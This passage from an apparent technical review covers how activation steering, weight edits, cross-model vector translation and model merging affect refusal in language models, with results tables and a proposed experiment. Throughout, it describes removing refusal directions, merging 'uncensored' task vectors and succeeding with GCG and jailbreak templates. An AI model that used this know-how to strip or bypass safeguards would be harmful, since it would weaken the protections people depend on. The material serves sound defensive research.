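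The gains are large for Gemma but uneven for Llama 2, where GCG still succeeded nearly half the time against the legal and financial models. The researchers ran GCG on the edited models, so the suffixes adapted to the new weights, but no attack exploited knowledge of the edit. They expect a sufficiently adaptive attack to get around it.

The figures for false refusals come from 1,000 everyday Alpaca instructions, few of which sound dangerous. On the same instructions, ordinary activation addition raised false refusals by 89 to 99 points, and Rank-One Safety Injection raised them by 6 to 10. The comparison doesn't include attack success rates for these two methods, so it doesn't show how much of SPECTRA's advantage comes from more accurate steering and how much from weaker steering. SPECTRA also needs some tuning, because the researchers chose α and the number of dimensions separately for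 each model.

### Subtracting what fine-tuning added

A developer who still has the original model can measure how fine-tuning shifted the activations and try to reverse the shift. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, did this with Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text. They fine-tuned it on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist answers. They asked it unrelated questions about other images, and a language model scored the worst of three answers to each question from 0 (harmless) to 100. Fine-tuning raised the average score from 1.4 to 70.7.

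Their vector is the average difference between the two models' activations on the same prompts:

c = mean of (h_tuned − h_original)

They subtracted α·c while the tuned model ran. With α = 1.1, the score fell to 55.3 at both layers they tested. With α = 1.7, it fell to 50.4 at layer 20 but rose to 69.1 at layer 25, probably because subtracting that much made the answers less coherent. Training the model further on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated field worked better, lowering the score to 40.8.

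At α = 1.1, subtracting c undid only about 22% of the rise in the score, even though subtracting c at full strength returns the tuned model's average activation to where it was before training, at least on the prompts used to compute c. Most of the damage must therefore come from changes that differ from prompt to prompt or from changes to the weights of later layers, which a vector at layer 20 does not change.

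This was a much harsher test than SPECTRA's. The training data was all harmful, and the score measures prejudice and other bad conduct in answers to ordinary questions, where refusal is not relevant. The experiment covers one small model, and it gives developers little reason to expect that one subtraction can repair a model trained on harmful data.

### Edits already written into the weights

A developer may also write a direction into the weights before release, and a customer may then fine-tune the model. To test whether such an edit survives, Glass and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They then trained every weight in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used 1,024 steps on general instructions and answers from the OpenOrca dataset, in which about one in 1,000 answers is a refusal. Reinforcement learning used about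 420 steps on prompts from an Anthropic dataset, with a reward model that gives harmful answers low scores.

They measured the edit's effect on behaviour by its preservation:

P = (R_original − R_trained) / (R_original − R_edited)

R is the share of 100 harmful requests that the model refuses at each stage. P is 1 if the edit's whole effect survives the training and 0 if refusals return to their original level. In Llama-3-8B, refusals fell from 98% to 4% after the edit and rose to 45% after supervised fine-tuning, so P = (98 − 45)/(98 − 4) = 0.56.

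A separate measure, the vector recovery ratio, concerns the weights themselves:

ρ = (|dᵀW_trained| − |dᵀW_edited|) / (|dᵀW_original| − |dᵀW_edited|)

Here |dᵀW| measures how strongly a matrix W can write along the refusal direction d. If it was 10 originally, 0 after the edit and 0.1 after training, then ρ = 0.01, meaning that training restored 1% of what the edit removed.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused. The last column is for a control in which Glass and colleagues gave unedited models the same supervised fine-tuning.

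| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised | Edited, then reinforcement | Unedited, then supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 | 99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 | 96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 | 98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 | 79 |
| Average | 90 | 6 | 61 | 7 | 94 |

On average, supervised fine-tuning undid 69% of the edit's effect and reinforcement learning undid 2%. In SOLAR, the edit still reduced refusals somewhat after training. The edited model refused fewer requests than the unedited SOLAR, which refused 79% after the same training. The effect appears entirely lost only when the edited model is compared with SOLAR's original refusal level, which it slightly exceeded.

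The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so these figures do not show that reinforcement learning is generally gentler than supervised training, and Glass and colleagues decline to compare them. The supervised data contained refusals for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, so if it almost never refuses, there are few refusals for the reward model to score highly.

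Training restored on average only 0.4% of what the edits had changed (mean ρ = 0.004 across 20 runs, which included edits for another behaviour). For the refusal edit under supervised fine-tuning, ρ averaged 0.010. ρ overstates the reversal because it includes any change training makes along d, whether or not that change resembles the original pattern of weights, and the resemblance was slight (average cosine 0.071). ρ also did not predict which models would start refusing again.

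Refusal must therefore have come back through a different mechanism. Glass and colleagues suspect that the recovered refusal no longer depends on the old direction, so steering again with a vector from before the training would have little effect on it, but they did not test this. They recommend steering at run time where possible, because a developer can then recompute the vector after each round of training.

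### Whether an edit that strengthens refusal would last

Results for removing refusal, as an attacker would, cannot be assumed to apply to strengthening it, as a defender would, because the same training data affects the two edits in opposite ways. A few refusals in a dataset counteract an edit that removes refusal and reinforce one that strengthens it. A dataset of only helpful answers does the reverse, and harmless data of that kind has repeatedly weakened refusal in ordinary chat models. The 2% loss under reinforcement learning therefore does not show that a safety edit would last equally well.

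The two edits also fail differently. After an edit that removes a direction, training has to build or revive another way to refuse. An edit that amplifies a direction depends on the refusal signal from earlier layers. If later training cuts that signal from 4 to 1, an edit that multiplies it by 1.5 produces 1.5 instead of 6 and no longer protects the model, even though the edit itself is unchanged. Domain fine-tuning can weaken this signal, as it did in SPECTRA's medical model.

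Glass and colleagues tested one strengthening edit, which amplified a direction for brief answers. It kept all of its effect after reinforcement learning and 73% on average after supervised fine-tuning, where three models kept the whole effect, Qwen3-14B kept 29% and SOLAR kept none. Qwen's answers were already short, so its loss amounts to only about 10 tokens. An amplifying edit can evidently survive training that does little to oppose it. Testing this for refusal would require repeating the experiment with an edit that strengthens refusal, and measuring jailbreaks as well as plain requests, because a model that already refuses 98% of plain requests can show almost no improvement on them.

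### Moving a vector to a different model

Separately trained models use different coordinate systems for their activations, so a steering vector from one must be translated before it can be used in another. Translation is mainly worthwhile when the defender has no harmful prompts for the new model, or when that model misbehaves too rarely to provide contrasting examples. Otherwise, the defender can compute a new vector with only a few hundred prompts.

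One approach fits the kind of linear map that can repair a frozen probe, here from the source model's activations to the target's:

h_target ≈ W·h_source + b

A steering vector is a difference between activations, so b cancels and the translated vector is Wv. Bonás and colleagues cite Oozeer and colleagues (2025) as a precedent for moving safety interventions from smaller to larger models this way. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a translated refusal-removing vector had the same effect as one extracted from the target model, in both directions between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. That test averaged over just 15 answers at each steering strength and covered only the removal of refusal.

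Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, use anchor prompts instead of a map between each pair of models. As in an anchored probe, a list of similarities to fixed prompts replaces the model's own coordinates, in this case a direction's cosines with 300 centred anchor activations. Kim and Han average the lists from several models into one list s. If the rows of A are the target model's own anchor activations, centred and scaled to length 1, the vector for that model is

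v = Aᵀs

The result is a weighted sum of the target's anchor activations, so the method needs no harmful prompts from the target at all.

| Method | What the target model must process | Evidence on safety steering | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map between Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Prompts shared with the source model | Same effect as a native refusal-removing vector | Very few test answers |
| Map in *PRISM* | Harmless prompts to fit the map, harmful ones to choose layer and strength | Changed harmful tool calls in siblings of up to 70 billion parameters | Each target needs its own tuning |
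| Anchor prompts | 300 fixed prompts | Raised refusals in Mistral 7B | Poor match for Gemma |

Kim and Han report that raising the steering strength from −5, which pushes the model toward compliance, to +5 increased Mistral's refusals by 22 percentage points on WildJailbreak, 43 on JailbreakBench and 46 on XSTest. A defender would see the gain over the unsteered model, which is presumably smaller. A random vector had almost no effect, so the translated direction carries information about refusal.

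In the anchor coordinates, directions for the same behaviour had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but only 0.19 between those models and Gemma 2. The mapped vectors transferred between two Gemma 2 models without apparent loss. Translation is probably easier within a model family, though the two studies used different methods and only one of them compared families.

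## What merging models does to refusal directions

A developer who wants to improve a chat model at both mathematics and programming can fine-tune one copy on each, then combine the copies' weights with no further training. Each fine-tune may have moved the refusal direction, and the merged model has some mixture of those movements. Whether the original direction still works depends on how they combine.

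### The merge formula

If θ stands for all of a model's weights, fine-tune i has the task vector τ_i = θ_i − θ_base. A merge adds these vectors to the base model:

θ_merged = θ_base + Σ λ_i f(τ_i)

The coefficient λ_i sets how much of each fine-tune to include, and f depends on the method.

In task arithmetic, f does not change the task vector. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) notes that adding two task vectors with coefficients of 0.5 is the same as averaging the two fine-tuned models.

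TIES is designed to stop fine-tunes from interfering with one another. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) divides it into three steps: drop the smallest changes, choose one sign for each weight, and merge only the changes that have that sign. If one fine-tune lowers a weight by 0.5 and another raises it by 0.3, task arithmetic with both coefficients at 1 lowers the weight by 0.2. TIES discards the smaller change and lowers the weight by 0.5.

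DARE sets a random share p of the weight changes from fine-tuning to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, about one change in ten survives, at ten times its original size. This keeps each change the same on average but adds random noise.

### How a small weight change shifts activations

If a matrix W becomes W + ΔW, its output on an input z shifts by ΔWz, so doubling ΔW doubles the shift. Across several layers, the effects also multiply. Suppose two layers each multiply their input by 1, and a merge raises both factors by 0.1. The combined factor is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, which is close to the 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 obtained by adding the separate effects. If the merge raises both factors by 0.5, the combined factor is 2.25, but adding the effects gives only 2.

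Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, apply the same approximation to a language model's activations:

h_merged = h_base + Σ λ_i g_i + remainder

Here g_i is the initial rate at which the activation changes as task vector i is added. The remainder depends on how sharply the activation curves as the coefficients grow, and its upper bound rises with the square of the coefficients. Averaging g_i over many prompts gives an ordinary steering vector, so adding a small multiple of a task vector has roughly the same effect as activation addition.

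At full strength, the approximation is considerably less effective than the merge itself. Kunda and colleagues trained adapters for three writing styles: laboured analogies, bullet points and archaic language. Merging the adapters by task arithmetic produced the requested styles 89% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 77% in Mistral-7B and 69% in Gemma-4-E2B. Adding the matching steering vectors at every layer instead produced them 76%, 33% and 34% of the time, respectively. The gap comes partly from the remainder and partly from using one average vector for every prompt, but the experiment does not separate the two.

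### When the base model's direction should survive

Averaging the equation over harmful prompts, doing the same for harmless ones and subtracting gives the merged model's difference in means:

r_merged ≈ r_base + Σ λ_i Δ_i

Δ_i is the average g_i on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. A skill that shifts all prompts equally has a Δ_i of zero and does not change the direction.

For example, let r_base = (4, 0), and suppose the Δs for mathematics and programming are (−0.4, 1) and (−0.6, 1). With both coefficients at 0.5, the merged difference is (3.5, 1), whose cosine with the old direction is 0.96. With both at 1, it is (3, 2), and the cosine is 0.83. Merging more skills can also increase the total drift. Ten unrelated drifts of length 1 typically add up to a length of about 3, but ten that point the same way add up to 10. Some shared drift is plausible, since fine-tuning on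 harmless data often weakens refusal.

The old direction should therefore remain usable if the summed drift is small compared with r_base. A detector's old threshold can still fail, because a shift common to all prompts moves every score. If d is the old direction scaled to length 1, the mean score of harmless prompts moves by the average of Σ λ_i (d·g_i) over those prompts. The old threshold works only if this change is small compared with the spread of their scores. Steering also works only if the later layers respond to the vector as they did before.

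Measuring the fine-tuned parents may predict a merge better than calculating from the base model. In *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) interpolated between the weights of models fine-tuned from the same base on different tasks. At each layer, the merged model's activations were close to the same interpolation of its parents' activations. If this holds for chat models, a frozen direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts by 4 in one parent and by 2 in the other should separate them by about 3 in an equal merge. But the evidence comes from image models and the text model T5, and activations can match closely overall despite an error in a small component. An activation of length 100 that is wrong by 5 along the refusal direction still has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the correct one.

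In *Watch Where You Linearize*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) show that predictions calculated from a base model can fail badly after fine-tuning. They took image models fine-tuned on one task and predicted how adding a fifth of another task's vector would change their outputs. Predictions from derivatives at the fine-tuned model had an average cosine of 0.95 with the real change, compared with 0.12 for derivatives at the shared pretrained model. The response to the second task's vector had turned by more than 45° within roughly the first twenty training steps. The g_i of a base model may therefore describe the effect of the first skill a developer adds, but not the effect of a second skill added after it.

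The distance to the merge also matters. For complete merges, the derivative at the fine-tuned model gave cosines of only 0.67 to 0.79, while derivatives at two points on the way to the merge gave 0.96 or more. In small tests on language models with LoRA, the derivative at the pretrained model was weak but still somewhat useful. *Revitalizing the Beginning* (2026), which merges models as they learn a series of tasks, found that activations shifted most in the deeper layers, so a direction from an earlier layer may be more likely to survive.

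### Refusals and jailbreaks in 120 merged models

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, measured how merging affects refusals. They made 120 merged models by adding each of two skills to each of three chat models, using four merging methods and five coefficients. One skill was mathematics, and the other came from a public "uncensored" version of each model with its refusal direction removed. They tested the merged models on 400 HarmBench requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two judges both rated it unsafe.

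Before merging, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B refused most plain harmful requests, with attack success rates (ASRs) of 20% and 17%. Merging in a mathematics skill left their refusals intact at every coefficient. Their measured ASRs fell to as low as 9% and 7%, but Ma and colleagues attribute most of the drop to how the judges scored copyright requests. The uncensored skill raised ASR steadily with the coefficient, to 61% on Qwen and 54% on Llama. Mistral-7B started at 48%, and both skills raised its ASR.

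The four methods gave almost the same results, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the task vector matters and the merging algorithm doesn't. Their design can't support the claim about the algorithm, because each merge added only one skill to a base. With a single task vector, TIES has no conflicting signs to resolve, and interpolating with the base gives the same weights as task arithmetic. It is still unknown how the methods compare when several skills conflict.

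The researchers then tried six public jailbreak templates on 50 of the requests. The templates succeeded on 66 to 76% of requests for the Qwen2.5-7B mathematics merges and 22 to 24% for the Llama ones, although both sets of merges had looked safe on plain requests. The table adds three models. All figures are attack success rates (ASR) in percent. The merges use a coefficient of 0.6, except in the Llama template figure, which covers several coefficients.

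| Model | Plain requests, unmerged | Plain requests, mathematics | Templates, unmerged | Templates, mathematics | Templates, uncensored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 10 | 76 | 70 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8 | 14 | 54 | 70 | 70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 2 | 64 | 60 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 8 | – | 22–24 | – |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 14 | 16 | 14 | 72 |

Most of this weakness was there before the merge. Template attacks already succeeded 76% of the time on the unmerged Qwen2.5-7B and 64% of the time on the unmerged Gemma, which were bases for the mathematics merges. Qwen2.5-14B may be an exception, but its rise from 54% to 70% is a difference of only eight requests. The clearest case of a merge creating a weakness is Phi-4-mini with the uncensored skill, where the success rate of template attacks rose from 16% to 72%.

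The templates are fixed, so they are not strictly adaptive attacks. GCG, which adapts to each model, gave similar results. It succeeded 48% of the time against the unmerged Qwen2.5-7B and 28 to 38% against its mathematics merges, compared with 22% against the unmerged Llama and 6 to 12% against its merges. A developer who attacks only the merged model could easily blame the merge for a weakness the unmerged model already had.

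### A safety subspace in the weights

Ma and colleagues also looked for a way to recognise dangerous task vectors before merging. They subtracted the weights of an "abliterated" copy, a public version with the refusal direction removed, from those of the base model. In each layer, they used singular value decomposition to find the few output directions that account for most of the difference. These directions form the safety subspace. If P projects onto it, a task vector's overlap score is

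overlap = |Pτ|² / |τ|²

The score is the share of the task vector's squared length that lies inside the subspace.

This subspace is closely related to the refusal direction in the activations. Removing the refusal direction d from a matrix W subtracts ddᵀW, whose outputs all lie along d, so the safety subspace for a matrix edited this way is the refusal direction itself. The subspaces in the study were almost one-dimensional.

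The uncensored task vectors had an overlap of 0.99 with the subspace, while those for mathematics, programming, medicine, finance and law had an overlap of about 0.001. The uncensored vectors scored so high partly because their models came from the same kind of edit that defined the subspace. A random change would also score about 0.001, since the subspace covers only a handful of directions out of thousands.

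A low overlap score does not guarantee safety. One uncensored version of Qwen, made by training on examples instead of editing, scored 0.001 but complied with 63% of plain harmful requests. Merging it raised the base model's ASR from 20% to 47%. An adapter trained on Alpaca scored 0.034 and raised ASR to 28%. The score measures only what a task vector writes along the refusal direction. A skill can also weaken the signal that reaches those matrices from earlier layers, as domain fine-tuning did in the medical model that SPECTRA repaired.

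SubSafe-Merge, Ma and colleagues' defence, removes the part of each task vector that lies inside the subspace before merging. On Qwen with the uncensored skill, it lowered ASR on plain requests from 46% to 18% and left maths scores unchanged. But 99% of that task vector lay inside the subspace, so removing that part left a model close to the original Qwen. A harder test would use a task vector that contains both a useful skill and a loss of refusal. On the uncensored version with the 0.001 score, SubSafe-Merge lowered ASR only from 47% to 45%, and under template attacks the repaired Qwen was as vulnerable as the unmerged one.

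The overlap score is computed from the weights alone. Ma and colleagues did not apply a refusal direction or probe from the base model to the merged models' activations, so their results do not show whether either would still work unchanged after merging.

### When two safety skills compete

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B to grade medical prompts on a four-point scale of harm and another to refuse jailbreaks, then merged the two with equal weights. The refusing copy resisted 88% of jailbreaks, and the merged models resisted 81 to 85%. Grading accuracy fell from 77% to at most 13%.

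The researchers attribute this to the difference in size between the task vectors. The refusal task vector was four to five times as long as the grading one in every layer, and the two were nearly at right angles. *DisTaC* (2025) proves that if the shorter of two perpendicular task vectors is δ times as long as the other, their sum has a cosine of 1/√(1 + δ²) with the longer one and δ/√(1 + δ²) with the shorter. For δ = 0.2, the cosines are 0.98 and 0.20.

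The task vectors' difference in length cannot be the whole explanation, because a plain average still contains half of the grading vector, however long the other is. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing copy on as little data as the grading copy, three of the four merging methods still gave grading accuracies of 10.5% or less. The fourth, which combines DARE with TIES, produced a model that reached 20% but resisted only 29% of jailbreaks.

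The paper measured only the models' answers, though it describes the result as a loss of harm recognition. A merged model that refuses to grade a prompt scores zero on it, even if its activations still represent the prompt as harmful. The original Gemma scored 0.3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because it did not answer in the required format. A probe on the merged models' activations could have shown whether they still recognised harmful prompts.

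### Merging as a repair

A merge can also restore refusals that fine-tuning has weakened. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, interpolated between a fine-tuned model and its aligned original:

θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_base + λθ_tuned

This is the same as multiplying the task vector by λ. To first order, this shrinks the refusal direction's drift by the same factor, so the repair works if the model can keep its new skill with less than the full task vector.

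For Llama-3-8B tuned on medical conversations, interpolation cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 30% to 0.3% on AdvBench's plain requests and from 39% to 4% on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful instructions. The medical score rose slightly. Farn and colleagues chose the interpolation weight λ by task performance alone, so the method requires no safety data. Interpolation helped less where fine-tuning had done little damage to safety, and on Qwen2.5-7B tuned to use software tools, ASR on HEx-PHI rose from 8.1% to 9.4%. The study did not test jailbreaks.

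Later methods add back a safety component instead of diluting the whole task vector. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, subtract the weights of a deliberately unsafe copy from those of the aligned model to get a safety vector. They then project it onto the main directions of the aligned model's activations on 128 harmful prompts and add the result to the fine-tuned model:

θ' = θ_tuned + α·P·(θ_aligned − θ_unsafe)

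Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on news classification, with harmful examples mixed in, left it refusing only 4% of AdvBench requests. LSSF raised this to 100%, while classification accuracy fell from 86% to 85%. RESTA, an older method that adds the whole safety vector, reached 51% refusals and 69% accuracy. LSSF's projection evidently removes parts of the safety vector that interfere with other abilities. In a separate test with a safety vector from jailbreak training, LSSF raised the original Llama's refusals of DAN-style jailbreaks from 81% to 92%. The main experiments didn't measure over-refusal, so they don't show whether the model that refused 100% of harmful requests also refused more harmless ones.

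LSSF relies on the aligned model's activation directions staying relevant after fine-tuning, and its results suggest that they do. But it writes those directions into the weights of one fine-tuned model, which is a different problem from using them to read or steer a merge of several models.

### The missing direct test

No published study appears to have taken a refusal vector or probe from a base model and applied it unchanged to merges of several fine-tuned models. The closest work covers only parts of this problem. Arditi and colleagues compared pretrained models' activations with the refusal directions of the corresponding chat models, and found high cosine similarity on harmful prompts and low similarity on harmless ones, but they did not test merged models. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) offers a workflow for comparing merged models with their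 parents that could include such a test. *DARTS* (2026) trains a module to correct a merged Llama-2-7B's final activations toward those of each fine-tuned parent. A similar correction toward the base model's activations might make a probe trained on the base model work on the merged one.

The experiment would start with an aligned chat model and about eight fine-tunes of it, most trained for ordinary skills and one or two with weakened refusal. The researchers would fix the direction, probe, threshold and steering strength on the original model. They would then merge two, four and eight fine-tunes by task arithmetic, TIES and DARE at several coefficients, in at least two model families. For each merge, they would measure the angle between the original direction and a recomputed one, the AUROC, and the false-positive and detection rates at the original threshold. They would also count refusals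 of jailbreaks and of harmless questions that sound dangerous, with and without steering by the original vector. The jailbreaks would include attacks adapted to the merged model and its defence.

Four comparisons would make the results interpretable:

| Comparison | What it would distinguish |
|---|---|
| The unmerged model under the same attacks | Inherited weakness from new weakness |
| Each fine-tuned parent alone | Damage from fine-tuning from damage caused by combining |
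| A direction and probe recomputed on the merged model | An outdated direction from a lost signal |
| A random vector of the same length | The effect of the refusal direction from that of any large push |

The parents' results would also let a developer test the averaging rule by comparing the frozen direction's gap between harmful and harmless prompts in each model. If the merge's gap is close to the weighted average of the parents' gaps, the developer could screen combinations before building them. If it is much smaller, the fine-tunes are interacting, and the developer would have to test every merge separately.
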